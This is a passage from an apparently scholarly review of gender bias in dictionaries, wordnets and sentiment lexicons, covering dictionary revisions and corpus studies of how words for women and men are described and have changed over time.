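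The team considered several replacements. "He or she" is wordy, puts the man first and leaves out people who use other pronouns. Alternating between "he" and "she" would be fair overall, but nobody reads all the definitions, so users would not notice the balance. After discussing it with the wordnet's contributors, the team chose singular "they" in most cases. The editors of the Collins COBUILD dictionary had already stopped using "he" for both sexes in 1987.

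The lengths of the definitions also moved closer together:

| Average words per definition | Princeton WordNet 3.1 | Open English Wordnet 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles for men | 9.61 | 9.52 |
| Roles for women | 8.08 | 8.67 |
| Neutral roles | 9.52 | 9.53 |

The gap in definition length between women and men shrank from about 1.5 words to just under 0.9. Some of this change may come from new entries rather than improvements to old ones, because the number of synsets for gendered roles almost doubled between the two versions. Length is also only a rough sign of quality. McCrae and colleagues defend "a female actor" as a short but complete definition of "actress". "A woman horseman" is just as short, but readers have to look up "horseman" to learn what the word means.

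### What the revision left undone

The largest imbalance remains in the 2024 release, which has entries for 2,722 named men and 398 named women, almost seven times as many men. The definitions are nearly the same length, at 14.0 and 13.5 words, so the imbalance is in who gets an entry. The project could not correct this quickly because it had suspended adding and removing proper names. McCrae and colleagues add that a fair selection would be hard to define, because societies long kept women out of the positions that made people famous.

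The school textbooks that Zhu and colleagues also analysed show a similar pattern. Nearly three-quarters of the nouns referring to men were names, but only about a third of those referring to women were. The other nouns for women were common nouns such as "mother".

The revision treats gender as having two values, which McCrae and colleagues list as a limitation. They did not measure sentiment, and nobody has rerun the VADER test on the new definitions, so it is unknown whether the difference of about 0.2 points got smaller. Deleting "slovenly woman" would presumably narrow it, but adding pairs would not change the wording of "kept woman". McCrae and colleagues also did not test whether any program gave fairer results with the new wordnet. Lexicons already built on the Princeton version, such as SentiWordNet, keep their old scores until someone rebuilds them.

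### The Danish Dictionary replaces its examples

Dictionaries for human readers raise the same problems in public. Nimb shows that Danish dictionaries have long been hostile to women. One from around 1700 illustrated "kvinde" (woman) with the saying that woman is Satan's tool. A later one, edited between 1918 and 1956, gave the word for "loudspeaker" a joking second sense, a woman who talks loudly or a lot, "especially a wife".

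In the 1980s and 1990s, many lexicographers hoped that corpora, large collections of text, would replace such opinions with facts. The Danish Dictionary was one of the first to rely fully on a corpus, of 40 million words from 1983 to 1992. But Jann Scheuer, who worked on the project, found that the word pairs in it were highly stereotyped. Typical pairs for men included "his colleagues", "his office", "his ideas" and "his firm", while those for women included "her hand", "her hair", "her mother" and "her laughter". He concluded that a dictionary that describes the language had to reproduce these stereotypes.

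The editors did so. In 2024, the online dictionary still listed "married women", "a beautiful woman" and "women and children" as typical phrases under "kvinde", and "wise man", "rich man" and "strong men" under "mand". As with the nouns in DanNet, the inequality lies in what the phrases are about, though none of them is an insult.

The editors have since changed their approach, mainly by revising quotations and labels rather than removing words. Jensen, Lorentzen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Thaipiger, muskelhunde og fulde svenskere* that the editors select words by frequency and don't exclude a common word just because it is offensive. One quotation that drew criticism illustrated "eftergivende" (compliant) with women who give in and accept living on other people's terms. The editors are replacing old quotations of this kind with newer, more neutral ones. They are making the originals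 less prominent rather than deleting them, so historians can still find them.

The dictionary's labels take more work to revise. Nimb and her colleagues started with words the dictionary already marks as derogatory and added near-synonyms from the same thesaurus groups. They have collected about 1,200 words that are or could become controversial, about 400 of them related to gender and sexuality. Grouping the words reveals inconsistent labels. For example, the dictionary labels "flæskebjerg" (mountain of pork) derogatory but "fedtklump" (lump of fat) merely informal, although both are words for a fat person.

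### Oxford's revision after the 2019 petition

Oxford University Press acted after a public campaign. In 2019, Maria Beatrice Giovanardi, a public relations manager, searched online for synonyms of "woman" and found that Oxford's dictionaries listed "bitch", "biddy" and "filly". About 30,000 people signed her petition for changes. Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger report in *The influence of the corpus on the representation of gender stereotypes* that Oxford said its dictionaries "strive to reflect, rather than dictate, language", and that it would make any changes on that basis.

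*One is a woman so that's encouraging too* (Pettini, 2021) reports that the editors examined thousands of examples, reworked around 500 entries that unnecessarily perpetuated sexist stereotypes, and set new standards for choosing examples. An earlier complaint, made by an anthropologist on Twitter in 2016, had started a similar argument.

Both publishers concentrated on the material around the words, especially the examples, and both presented this as compatible with describing the language. The main difference is what prompted the work. Oxford's review followed a campaign about one entry and spread to hundreds of others. The Danish editors also receive many complaints, but Nimb wants to find problem words before users do. It is harder to say how much either revision changed the way entries describe women. The figure of five hundred entries measures only the amount of work done, and there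 is no before-and-after count like the one for Open English Wordnet.

### Whether dictionaries should only record usage

Oxford's first reply rests on a serious principle, that dictionaries should record how people use words. If people call women "bitches", a reader who meets the word needs to find its meaning, and a dictionary that left that meaning out would give a false picture of English. Mohammad applies the same principle when he argues for keeping prejudiced scores in emotion lexicons.

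The principle assumes that there is a single usage to record. Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger tested this for German. They had noticed that elexiko, a modern dictionary with no examples inherited from older works, still described women and men in stereotyped ways. Its entry for "Mann" (man) gave a prominent place to what men do, and its entry for "Frau" (woman) to what happens to women. Since elexiko relied on newspapers, they compared three corpora: newspapers, popular magazines and fiction. In each, they looked for the words most strongly associated with "Mann" and "Frau" within a sentence. The adjectives included these:

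| Corpus | With "Frau" | With "Mann" |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, 1947–2020 | pregnant, employed, raped | armed, masked, drunk, previously convicted, powerful |
| Magazines, 2005–2020 | self-confident, employed, attractive, independent | attractive, married, bearded, naked, gay |
| Fiction, 1893–2011 | blond, pretty, married, divorced, pregnant | gaunt, stocky, bearded, lanky |

A dictionary based on the newspapers would associate men with crime and women with being its victims. One based on the magazines would describe women as independent and men partly by their looks. The newspaper list also shows a risk of deriving sentiment scores from text. "Mann" could score low because of crimes that men commit, and "Frau" because of crimes against women.

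The comparison has limits. The newspaper corpus has more than a hundred times as many words as either the magazine or the fiction corpus, and the fiction is much older. The magazines include *Brigitte*, which is aimed at women, so "self-confident" may reflect the readership. Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger also interpreted the lists by eye and did not measure how much they differed. Still, the lists are enough to support their main point, that an editor who chooses newspapers has already influenced what the entry for "woman" will contain.

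A better mix of texts may not be enough, however. The makers of the Danish corpus had deliberately included magazines, fiction, diaries and speech alongside newspapers, and a third of the writers were women. In an unpublished 1996 study, Nimb checked the texts by women separately and found the word pairs just as stereotyped. Newspapers still made up a large share of the corpus, which may have contributed. Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger suggest analysing each type of text separately and comparing the lists, because an editor working from a blend of all the texts couldn't see which ones a pattern comes from.

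Even with a fixed corpus, editors must choose which sentence illustrates a word. A common word may occur in thousands of sentences, and frequency does not determine which one to use. A sentence about a company or a man can explain "compliant" as well as the quotation about women who give in, so replacing that quotation does not make the dictionary's description of the word any worse. The appeal to usage is therefore a weak argument for keeping it.

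The case for recording actual usage is stronger for lists of typical phrases, because these lists are meant to show which phrases are frequent. If "a beautiful woman" is among the most common phrases with "woman", leaving it out makes the list less accurate. In one German dictionary of word combinations, the editors dealt with this by deliberately giving the entries for "Mann" and "Frau" a parallel structure. Readers can then compare the two, but the editors have to revise the corpus results by hand.

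The argument that dictionaries should follow usage is strongest when it concerns which words they list. German has the fixed expressions "leichtes Mädchen" (literally "light girl", a promiscuous woman) and "schwerer Junge" ("heavy boy", a hardened criminal). The linguist Damaris Nübling, whom Müller-Spitzer and Rüdiger quote, criticises dictionaries for dramatising gender, but does not ask them to invent opposite-sex counterparts for these expressions. McCrae and colleagues followed a similar rule when they added "trophy husband", which people use, but left out a female equivalent of "hodman".

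In the mid-1990s, after the end of apartheid, the editors of a large Afrikaans dictionary went further and left racist words out of the printed version. They considered it a duty to society not to repeat language that had caused great pain. That choice is defensible for a printed book in those circumstances, but readers who encounter such a word cannot look it up there, whereas a clear label would warn them and still explain the word.

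The Danish Language Council, which publishes the official spelling dictionary, reviewed how the dictionary presents women and men. It found that compounds ending in "-kvinde" (-woman) were better established in actual use than the dictionary suggested, according to its newsletter, Nyt fra Sprognævnet (2023). The old selection of words was therefore both unequal and out of date, so treating women fairly and recording usage accurately required the same change.

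Usage is harder to establish when people disagree about whether a word is offensive. The Danish Dictionary labels one racial term "mostly derogatory", but one user complained that it is always derogatory and another that it is perfectly objective. A corpus cannot settle this, because it rarely shows how old the writers were or how readers took the word. Nimb therefore proposes that linguists of different ages and genders rate each sensitive word separately for how taboo it is, whether speakers mean to insult and whether hearers take offence. Where the raters disagree, the dictionary could report the disagreement instead of choosing one label.

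This would give editors better evidence than their own intuition, and the ratings could supply the information the Danish Sentiment Lexicon lacks. But linguists are an unusual group of speakers, and even a varied panel of them may not rate words as the public would. The ratings would also go out of date quickly. Nimb cites the BBC, which revises its guidance on offensive language every four or five years.

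## Do words for women become more negative over time?

Schulz's hand-picked examples cannot show how often words for women become more negative, or whether this happens less often to words for men. A fair test needs many matched pairs of words for women and men, chosen without regard to their history, and a way to measure sentiment in old texts. The words for men are needed as a control because decline may be common in words of every kind. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) compared word meanings in the 1910s and the 2000s. About 75% of the words had moved towards negative features and about half towards positive ones (a word could do both). A falling score for "mistress" is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment unless the score for "master" fell less.

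In *A computational evaluation of gender asymmetry in semantic change*, Schnell and Xu (2021) ran a test of this kind on two centuries of English and French books and found a gap between the sexes in English but not in French. Levshina and colleagues studied more recent texts in English, Chinese and Russian and found no consistent sign that writers are more negative about women.

### Scoring a word by its neighbours

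Schnell and Xu adapted a formula from Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003). It relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂( p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

PMI is 0 if the words meet as often as chance predicts, 1 if they meet twice as often and 2 if they meet four times as often. Schnell and Xu used a variant, positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every value below zero with zero. A word's sentiment is the sum of its associations with positive seed words minus the sum of its associations with negative ones:

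sentiment(w) = Σ PPMI(w, positive seed) − Σ PPMI(w, negative seed)

Turney and Littman used seven positive seeds, such as "good", "nice" and "excellent", and seven negative ones, such as "bad", "nasty" and "wrong". Their method, using plain PMI and web searches, correctly labeled most of the 3,596 test words. Schnell and Xu used longer seed lists, from the General Inquirer for English and a lexicon called Polarimots for French.

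This example uses four seeds and invented counts for "mistress". For simplicity, the number of co-occurrences expected by chance is the same in both decades.

| Seed | Meetings expected by chance | Meetings in the 1800s | PPMI | Meetings in the 1990s | PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 20 | 80 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| excellent | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| bad | 10 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| wrong | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

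In the 1800s the score is (2 + 1) − (1 + 0) = 2, and in the 1990s it is (1 + 0) − (2 + 1) = −2, a change of −4. The score does not depend on what "bad" refers to, so a sentence about a good mistress and her bad servant would bring "mistress" closer to both seeds.

### English and French pairs from 1800 to 2000

Schnell and Xu took their association scores from data that other researchers had computed for each decade from Google Books. They included a word only if it occurred at least 500 times in a decade. Their English pairs came from an existing list and included occupations ("actor" and "actress"), family members ("son" and "daughter") and animals ("bull" and "cow"). For French, they translated these pairs and added the most common French pairs. For each word, they subtracted its earliest score from its latest.

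| Pairs | Number | Mean change, words for males | Mean change, words for females | Pairs in which the male word moved further in the positive direction | p-value for the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English nouns | 100 | +2.61 | −0.50 | 62 | 0.013 |
| French nouns | 100 | +0.78 | +0.77 | 48 | 0.49 |
| French adjectives | 191 | +0.19 | −0.22 | 100 | 0.23 |
| French nouns for occupations | 25 | +1.35 | +0.06 | not reported | 0.15 |

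The English result supports a difference between words for women and words for men, but it is weak evidence that words for women became more negative. Their average change was −0.50, which is well within what chance could produce given how much the changes varied (standard deviation 9.80). The male words' rise of 2.61 is harder to attribute to chance. Most of the gap comes from male words improving, whereas Schulz claimed that female words get worse.

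Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, found a similar pattern. They listed the words most closely associated with men and with women in each decade and averaged modern ratings of how pleasant those words are. The words associated with men became slightly more positive between 1800 and 1999, while those associated with women showed no significant trend. When they looked only at personality traits, they found no significant trend for either group. They also used Google Books, so their findings are not independent confirmation, although they report similar results in a smaller collection of American texts.

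The English p-value is also probably somewhat too low. Schnell and Xu counted a word more than once if it belonged to several pairs, so the 100 pairs are not all independent evidence. The animal words are a poor guide to attitudes to women. "Cow" started slightly more positive than "bull" and fell much further, but some of the sentences containing these words must have been about cattle.

### The check for regression to the mean

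Because of regression to the mean, an unusually high or low score is likely to be closer to average when measured again, even if nothing real has changed. If the female words happened to start higher, they would tend to fall relative to the male ones. Schnell and Xu therefore split the pairs by which word scored higher at the start.

| Pairs | Number | Change, male words | Change, female words | Which sex gained, and by how much |
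|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, female word higher at first | 60 | +3.45 | −2.38 | male words, by 5.83 |
| English, male word higher at first | 40 | +1.35 | +2.32 | female words, by 0.97 |
| French nouns, female word higher at first | 54 | +2.36 | +0.04 | male words, by 2.32 |
| French nouns, male word higher at first | 46 | −1.07 | +1.63 | female words, by 2.70 |

In French, the word that started lower caught up by about the same amount whether it was male or female, as regression to the mean predicts. In English, male words that started lower caught up far more than female words that started lower, and a further test suggested that this difference was not due to chance (p < 0.007).

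The English figures allow a rough estimate of how much gender could explain beyond regression. If regression were equally strong in both groups, it would account for about 3.4 points in each, the average of 5.83 and 0.97. The remaining 2.4 points would favour male words in both. This estimate assumes that the starting gaps were about the same size in the two groups, but Schnell and Xu do not report those gaps.

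The split also shows that the female word started with the better score in 60 of the 100 English pairs.

### Other possible causes of the English gap

Female words also became common much faster than male words. Between their first and last appearances in the data, the English male words became 21 times as frequent on average, and the female words 86 times. Some of the female words, such as "policewoman" and "chairwoman", are recent. Schnell and Xu suggest that a word reflects existing prejudice more closely as more people use it. If so, a female word's score could fall while attitudes stayed the same. French has long had separate forms for women, so its female words may have changed less in this way.

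How often a word appears can also distort the measurement. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that scores based on word embeddings made common words look more male, even after the researchers shuffled the text at random. A score based on PMI did not have this problem. This is reassuring for Schnell and Xu, though the test measured how male or female a word seems, not how positive it is.

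Their seed lists could also skew the results, because the General Inquirer has more negative words than positive ones. A word that picks up associations of every kind as it spreads could therefore get a more negative score. This would affect female words more because they spread faster. Schnell and Xu did not test for this effect, but they could by repeating the analysis with equal numbers of positive and negative seeds.

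The seeds also change meaning. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) found that more than 5% of positive and negative words completely reversed their sentiment over 150 years. "Pathetic", for instance, used to be closer in meaning to "passionate", so a modern list would wrongly score an old sentence about a "pathetic" heroine as negative. Such errors affect words for both sexes, and they distort the comparison only if writers used the shifting words more for one sex.

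Schnell and Xu suspect that grammatical gender explains why French differs from English, but two languages are too few to show this, and they did not test whether the difference between the languages could be due to chance. The French result also concerns only change over time, so French words for women could have been at a constant disadvantage for two hundred years and still shown no trend.

### How writers describe women and men in three languages

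Levshina and colleagues asked whether writers express more negative feelings about women than about men, and whether any gap has narrowed. They chose seven pairs of words that exist in English, Russian and Chinese: "woman" and "man", "girl" and "boy", "mother" and "father", "daughter" and "son", "sister" and "brother", "wife" and "husband", and "mother-in-law" and "father-in-law". They collected about 76,000 sentences from American fiction and 86,000 from Russian fiction, all from 1950 to 2019. They could not get enough Chinese fiction, so they used 91,000 sentences from news reports published between 1991 and 2010.

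They used aspect-based sentiment analysis, which labels the attitude towards one particular thing in a sentence. In "I love the pizza at this restaurant, but the service is terrible", the label for "pizza" is positive and the label for "service" is negative. They used two systems, PyABSA and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. PyABSA was trained mainly on customer reviews, so it might treat descriptions of people like descriptions of products such as laptops and shampoo. They gave GPT-3.5 a few worked examples and told it to answer "neutral" in unclear cases. Because of the cost, they used it to label only about 26,000 sentences in total.

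They analysed the labels with mixed-effects models, which estimate the effect of gender while allowing for differences between groups of sentences, such as those from one novel or about one pair of words. Without this step, one novel that describes mothers-in-law very negatively could be mistaken for a general pattern. For each set of labels, one model predicted whether a description was neutral, and another predicted whether the other descriptions were positive or negative.

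| Texts | System | Labels that matched human ones | Neutral descriptions | Positive or negative descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | PyABSA | 59.0% | more often of men (singular words only) | slightly more positive about women |
| English fiction | GPT-3.5 | 72.0% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Chinese news | PyABSA | 42.0% | more often of men | no significant difference |
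| Chinese news | GPT-3.5 | 67.4% | depended on the news agency | no significant difference |
| Russian fiction | PyABSA | 26.5% | more often of men | slightly more positive about men in some cases |
| Russian fiction | GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | more often of men | no significant difference |

Only the Russian PyABSA labels supported the idea that writers are more negative about women, and only for singular words and in books by women. By contrast, in the English PyABSA labels, the odds of a positive label over a negative one were about 7% higher for women, a difference of less than two percentage points. This difference disappeared in the smaller sample that GPT-3.5 labelled. One English pair stood out, with GPT-3.5 labelling "mother-in-law" negative noticeably more often than "father-in-law".

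The difference in neutral descriptions was more consistent. It appeared in four of the six sets of labels and agrees with earlier research on adjectives in books. In PyABSA's labels for the Chinese news, the odds of a neutral description were about 1.6 times as high for men as for women. In GPT-3.5's labels for Russian fiction, they were about 1.3 times as high.

The gap did not close over time in any of the three languages. It grew in the Russian PyABSA labels, but this trend did not appear in the GPT-3.5 labels or in the smaller sample. Levshina and colleagues had expected social progress to narrow the gap. They suggest that sexism may be too deep-rooted for recent progress to have changed it, or that fiction and news do not yet reflect this progress.

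### How far to trust the labels

PyABSA did worse on Russian than random guessing, which would be right about 33% of the time with three labels. It rarely chose "neutral", although most of the sentences people had checked were neutral. GPT-3.5 did much better, but partly because of this imbalance, since a program that always answered "neutral" would also have scored well. On a measure that gives each label equal weight, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.46 and 0.54 out of 1.

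Errors of this kind tend to hide real differences, because when a system often mislabels sentences about both sexes, the two sets of labels look more alike than the sentences are. The lack of a gap in the GPT-3.5 labels is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than a sample of that size would normally provide. The Russian finding on neutral descriptions is more convincing because it came from the better system.

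Levshina and colleagues also tested whether the gendered word itself influenced the label, by swapping that word in 1,000 sentences from each collection and running PyABSA again. The label stayed the same in 87.1% of the English sentences, 89% of the Chinese ones and 89.3% of the Russian ones, so most labels depended on the rest of the sentence. The results varied by word pair. In English, about 92% of labels stayed the same when "daughter" was changed to "son", but only about 83% did when "sister" was changed to "brother".

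The other 12.9% of English labels are still a problem, because the gender gap was so small. If most of those changes went in one direction, the system's own bias could have created or hidden a gap of two percentage points. Levshina and colleagues found no systematic pattern across the languages, but do not report how many labels became more positive and how many became more negative. They also point out that some changes may be reasonable, because "a pretty man" does not mean quite the same as "a pretty woman".

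### Why both studies can be right

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schnell and Xu found that English male words gained on female ones, mostly by becoming more positive. Levshina and colleagues found that writers since 1950 have not been consistently more negative about women. Both can be true, for several reasons:

- **Words.** Levshina and colleagues used seven pairs of everyday words. Schnell and Xu's longer list included occupations and animals, and any of these could have produced the gap even if "mother" and "daughter" kept their standing.
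- **Period.** Schnell and Xu compared only the first and last scores, so the gap could have opened before 1950. In that case, a study of later texts would not detect the change.
- **Texts.** Google Books mixes fiction with non-fiction, while the later study used novels and news.
- **Measure.** Schnell and Xu counted the words near a noun, whereas Levshina and colleagues tried to measure the writer's attitude to the person.

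The last difference may matter most. The invented sentence "The cruel drunkard beat his wife" places "wife" close to negative words, which would lower the word's score in Schnell and Xu's method. A good aspect-based system would label the attitude to the wife as neutral or sympathetic. If books came to discuss violence against women more openly, Schnell and Xu's scores could fall while writers' attitudes to women improved.

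Other research shows that the trend depends on the type of text. *Gender bias, social bias, and representation* examined the words closest in meaning to "man" and "woman" in seventy years of Hollywood and Bollywood films. The pleasantness of these words followed a similar course for both sexes, with a low point between 1970 and 1999. In contrast, *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) found that references to women became more detestable over fourteen years in extremist men's online communities. A word can become an insult in one community but not in others, and an average over all texts would hide this.

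### Does general hostility cause derogation?

Schulz considered prejudice the main cause of semantic derogation. If writers were generally hostile to women, ordinary words such as "woman" and "daughter" would appear in more negative descriptions than "man" and "son". Levshina and colleagues did not find this, and they conclude that derogation probably has other causes.

Their result weakens the simplest version of the theory, in which a general dislike of women makes every word for them more negative. But it provides little evidence about the centuries in which many of Schulz's examples changed. "Courtesan", for instance, had lost its respectable meaning long before 1950. The result is also compatible with narrower prejudices. People can speak warmly of mothers and daughters while despising unmarried or promiscuous women, and those attitudes would affect "spinster" and "mistress" without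 changing the average for "mother".

Sentiment labels can miss sexism as well. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used a language model to find sexist passages in speeches about women's political rights, then ran a sentiment program on the 886 sexist speeches. The program rated 87% of the speeches with hostile sexism negative, but also 77% of those with benevolent sexism, so its ratings did little to distinguish the two.

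The shortage of neutral descriptions suggests another explanation. If writers judge women more often than men, favourably or unfavourably, words for women are more likely to acquire a connotation. This alone would produce improvements as well as declines, but Borkowska and Kleparski found more declines than improvements among words for women. Another cause, such as the steady demand for euphemisms for prostitution, would have to explain the larger number of declines.

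Sökefeld used five German dictionaries from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century to test two explanations for why words for women become more negative. Keller attributes the change to politeness, and Nübling attributes it to women's low standing. The dictionaries offer some support for each. One from the late eighteenth century notes that speakers called women of lower rank "Frau" to show them some respect, the kind of polite use that would lower the word's status in Keller's account. The same dictionary describes this process for "Herr", so this kind of decline was not limited to words for women.

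The example sentences fit Nübling's account better, though not in every respect. They contained 15 negative judgements of individual women and 33 of individual men, but 25 of the 33 came from entries for one word, "Bube" (a boy or scoundrel). All five sentences that disparaged a whole sex were about women, and four appeared under "Weib", which was then still an ordinary word for a woman and is now an insult. Five sentences are too few for a firm conclusion, but politeness alone cannot explain how "Weib" became an insult because, as Nübling objects, overusing a compliment removes a favourable meaning without adding an unfavourable one.

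## Adjectives and verbs used of women and men in books and news

Writers can be equally favourable to women and men and still praise them for different things. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) studied 3.5 million English books and found that positive adjectives for women were more often about the body than those for men, but that the overall shares of positive and negative words did not differ significantly between the sexes. Smaller studies of British texts, celebrity magazines and reviews of professors also found more attention to women's looks, though how much more varies with the kind of text.

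### Linking each word to its noun

Hoyle and colleagues used 11 billion words of text from books, which other researchers had already run through a parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences. The books date from 1900 to 2008 and include fiction and non-fiction, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Women are beautiful, men rational*.

The researchers looked for 22 pairs of nouns, such as "daughter" and "son" or "actress" and "actor", along with "she" and "he". Most of the nouns are family words, titles or occupations. "Witch" and "wizard" are on the list, but "spinster", "mistress" and "widow" are not, so the study says little about the words that Schulz discussed. For each noun, the researchers collected three kinds of word:

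- adjectives that describe it, as in "the brave sister" (about 37 million examples)
- verbs of which it is the subject, as in "the sister laughed" (41 million)
- verbs of which it is the object, as in "they praised the sister" (14 million)

This is more precise than counting all the words nearby. In the invented sentence "The cruel drunkard beat his wife", "cruel" no longer affects the result for "wife" because it describes the drunkard, but "beat" still does because "wife" is its object.

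### A model with hidden sentiment

The books are not labelled to show whether a writer used a word positively, negatively or neutrally. Hoyle and colleagues therefore built a model that treats sentiment as a hidden variable, inferred from the counts and a sentiment lexicon.

The model describes each example as the result of three choices: a noun n, then a sentiment s, then an adjective or verb v that fits both. The probability of the combination is the product of the three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

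p(v, n, s) = p(n) × p(s | n) × p(v | s, n)

The last factor starts with how common the word is in general, m(v), and adds a deviation, η, for each of three features of the noun: its basic form, gender and number. For "stewardesses", these features are "steward", female and plural.

p(v | s, n) ∝ exp( m(v) + η_form(v, s) + η_gender(v, s) + η_number(v, s) )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If "lovely", as a positive word, has a deviation of 1.1 for female nouns, a female noun roughly triples its weight, because e^1.1 is about 3. The separate deviation for the basic form helps keep "royal", which suits both kings and queens, from looking like a male word just because books mention kings more often. The researchers ranked words by their gender deviations alone.

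Because nobody observes the sentiment, the model adds up the probabilities for all three possibilities:

p(v, n) = Σ p(v, n, s), summed over positive, negative and neutral

It then adjusts the deviations until these totals fit the counts from the books. Nothing so far would make the three hidden groups correspond to positive, negative and neutral. The researchers therefore added a penalty for departing from a lexicon that merges several older ones and records how certain each label is. A second penalty keeps most deviations at zero. The model looks for the highest value of:

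fit to the counts − α × (sum of the deviations) − β × KL( q(s | v) ‖ p(s | v) )

Here q is the lexicon's estimate of a word's sentiment, p is the model's, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. A larger β gives the lexicon more influence. The researchers tried five values of α and eight of β, from 0.00001 to 100, and averaged the results.

The method is closely related to PMI, the measure behind Schnell and Xu's scores. If gender is the only feature and the model has no sentiment or penalties, then p(v | g) = exp(m(v) + η) / Z, where g is the gender and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since exp(m(v)) is the word's overall probability, p(v), it follows that:

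PMI(v, g) = log( p(v | g) / p(v) ) = η − log Z

Z is the same for every word used with a given gender, so both methods rank the words in the same order.

### What writers praise and criticise

These are some of the words with the largest deviations:

| Kind of word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | pretty, beautiful, chaste, fertile | faithful, responsible, brave, rational |
| Negative adjectives | barren, hysterical, ugly, unmarried | unjust, violent, weak, stupid |
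| Positive verbs, as subject | smile, dance, kiss, giggle | succeed, protect, rescue, win |
| Negative verbs, as subject | weep, gossip, scold, scream | fight, murder, cheat, threaten |
| Positive verbs, as object | marry, woo, kiss, protect | praise, thank, honor, reward |

The verb "protect" is positive for men who protect and for women who are protected. A sentiment score would count both uses as favourable, although this division of roles is typical of benevolent sexism.

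To test the pattern, Hoyle and colleagues took the 200 adjectives with the largest deviations for each sex and sentiment and used an existing resource to sort them into thirteen kinds of meaning, such as body, feeling and behaviour. They then used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the male and female labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Adjectives for women were more often about the body (p < 0.03) and emotions, and these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

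The University of Copenhagen reports that positive and neutral adjectives about the body and appearance were about twice as frequent for women as for men, and negative verbs about the body were five times as frequent. But the tests compared only the words most strongly associated with one sex, so the ratios probably overstate the difference in ordinary descriptions.

The verbs showed fewer differences. Verbs with women as their subject were more often about the body than those with men, but verbs with women or men as their object did not differ significantly in kind of meaning.

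The rankings also agree to some extent with the stereotypes people report. The correlation with the model's results was 0.59 for 63 adjectives that a 1975 study had classed as typical of women or men, and 0.33 for the 300 adjectives of Williams and Best. One reason for the mismatch is that writers mention what is unusual. For example, people consider "effeminate" a feminine adjective, but in these books it describes only men.

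### Overall sentiment

For overall sentiment, Hoyle and colleagues used a simpler version of the model, without the hidden variable, and looked up the 200 most gendered words for each sex in the merged lexicon. Only one of their nine comparisons was significant: adjectives for men were more often neutral, at 36%. The differences in these shares were not significant:

- positive adjectives and negative adjectives
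- positive, negative and neutral verbs with the person as subject
- positive, negative and neutral verbs with the person as object

When the person was the object of the verb, the figures for men and women were almost identical. For men, 37% of the verbs were positive and 34% negative, compared with 36% and 35% for women.

These results do not support the claim that writers use more negative words about women. The difference in neutral adjectives is the same kind of gap that Levshina and colleagues later found in most of their sets of labels. It could mean that writers judge women more often, but some of it may come from the subjects of history books. The neutral adjectives for men include "Prussian", "Bavarian", "feudal" and "Merovingian", which probably come from histories of kings and dukes. "Man" also accounts for about 40 million of the 63 million male nouns, and it sometimes means people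 in general, as in "primitive man".

Similar totals can also hide different kinds of negativity. The negative adjectives for women include "battered", "undernourished" and "untreated", which describe harm or neglect, whereas those for men include "unjust" and "brutal", which express criticism. A lexicon counts both kinds as negative, just as VADER rated the WordNet definition that mentioned a dead husband as negative.

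### "Man" and "woman" in the British National Corpus

Earlier studies compared fewer nouns in smaller collections. Pearce (2008), in *Investigating the Collocational Behaviour of MAN and WOMAN in the BNC*, examined the 100-million-word British National Corpus. According to the summary of his results in *‘Medical Men’ and ‘Mad Women’* (2017), the collocates linked men with competition, reason, aggression and dominance, and women with uncontrolled emotion, physical weakness and subordination. "Neurotic" and "silly" were more typical of women, and "hysterical" occurred only with women. Both sexes were described by their bodies, men as "barrel-chested" and "stout" and women as "buxom" and "slender".

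*‘Medical Men’ and ‘Mad Women’* also has its own lists of the hundred adjectives that most often come directly before "woman" and before "man" in the same corpus. Many adjectives are on both lists, including "young", "old", "good", "clever" and "attractive". The list for "woman" has six adjectives for attractiveness, compared with four for "man". Among the words for marital status, "married" and "single" are on both lists, but "divorced", "lone" and "unmarried" are only on the list for "woman".

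Some of the contrasts arise because each list includes only the top hundred phrases. "Man" is the more common word, so a phrase with "man" needed about 25 occurrences to make its list, while "unmarried woman" made the list for "woman" with 10. "Silly woman" is listed with 17 occurrences, but "silly man" could have been just as frequent and still be missing. This happened with "stupid", which occurs 18 times with each noun but appears only in the list for "woman". Equal counts would still mean a lower rate for men, so the right comparison is each phrase's share of all mentions of its noun.

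Two other studies summarised in the 2017 article offer more support for the claim that women are described more negatively. Gesuato found that adjectives for women and girls were more likely to be unfavourable or about beauty than those for men and boys. Romaine found that "spinster" had mostly negative collocates in the British National Corpus, while "bachelor" had mostly descriptive or positive ones. Romaine's finding does not contradict the result for books, because that study did not include "spinster".

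### Celebrities and professors

Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, compared celebrity magazine articles with student reviews of computer science professors in the United States. Two-thirds of the 15,917 articles, which came from *People*, *UsWeekly* and *E!News*, were about women, as were 28% of the 283,973 reviews.

The researchers worked out each celebrity's sex from the pronouns on their Wikipedia page, and each professor's from the pronouns in their reviews. They randomly removed texts about the more common sex until the sexes were balanced, then tested whether each word occurred unusually often in texts about one sex. After correcting for thousands of tests, they found more than 500 words in the magazines and more than 200 in the reviews that were linked to one sex.

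| Texts | Linked to women | Linked to men |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity magazines, nouns | gown, wedding, pregnancy, hair | movie, director, president, assault |
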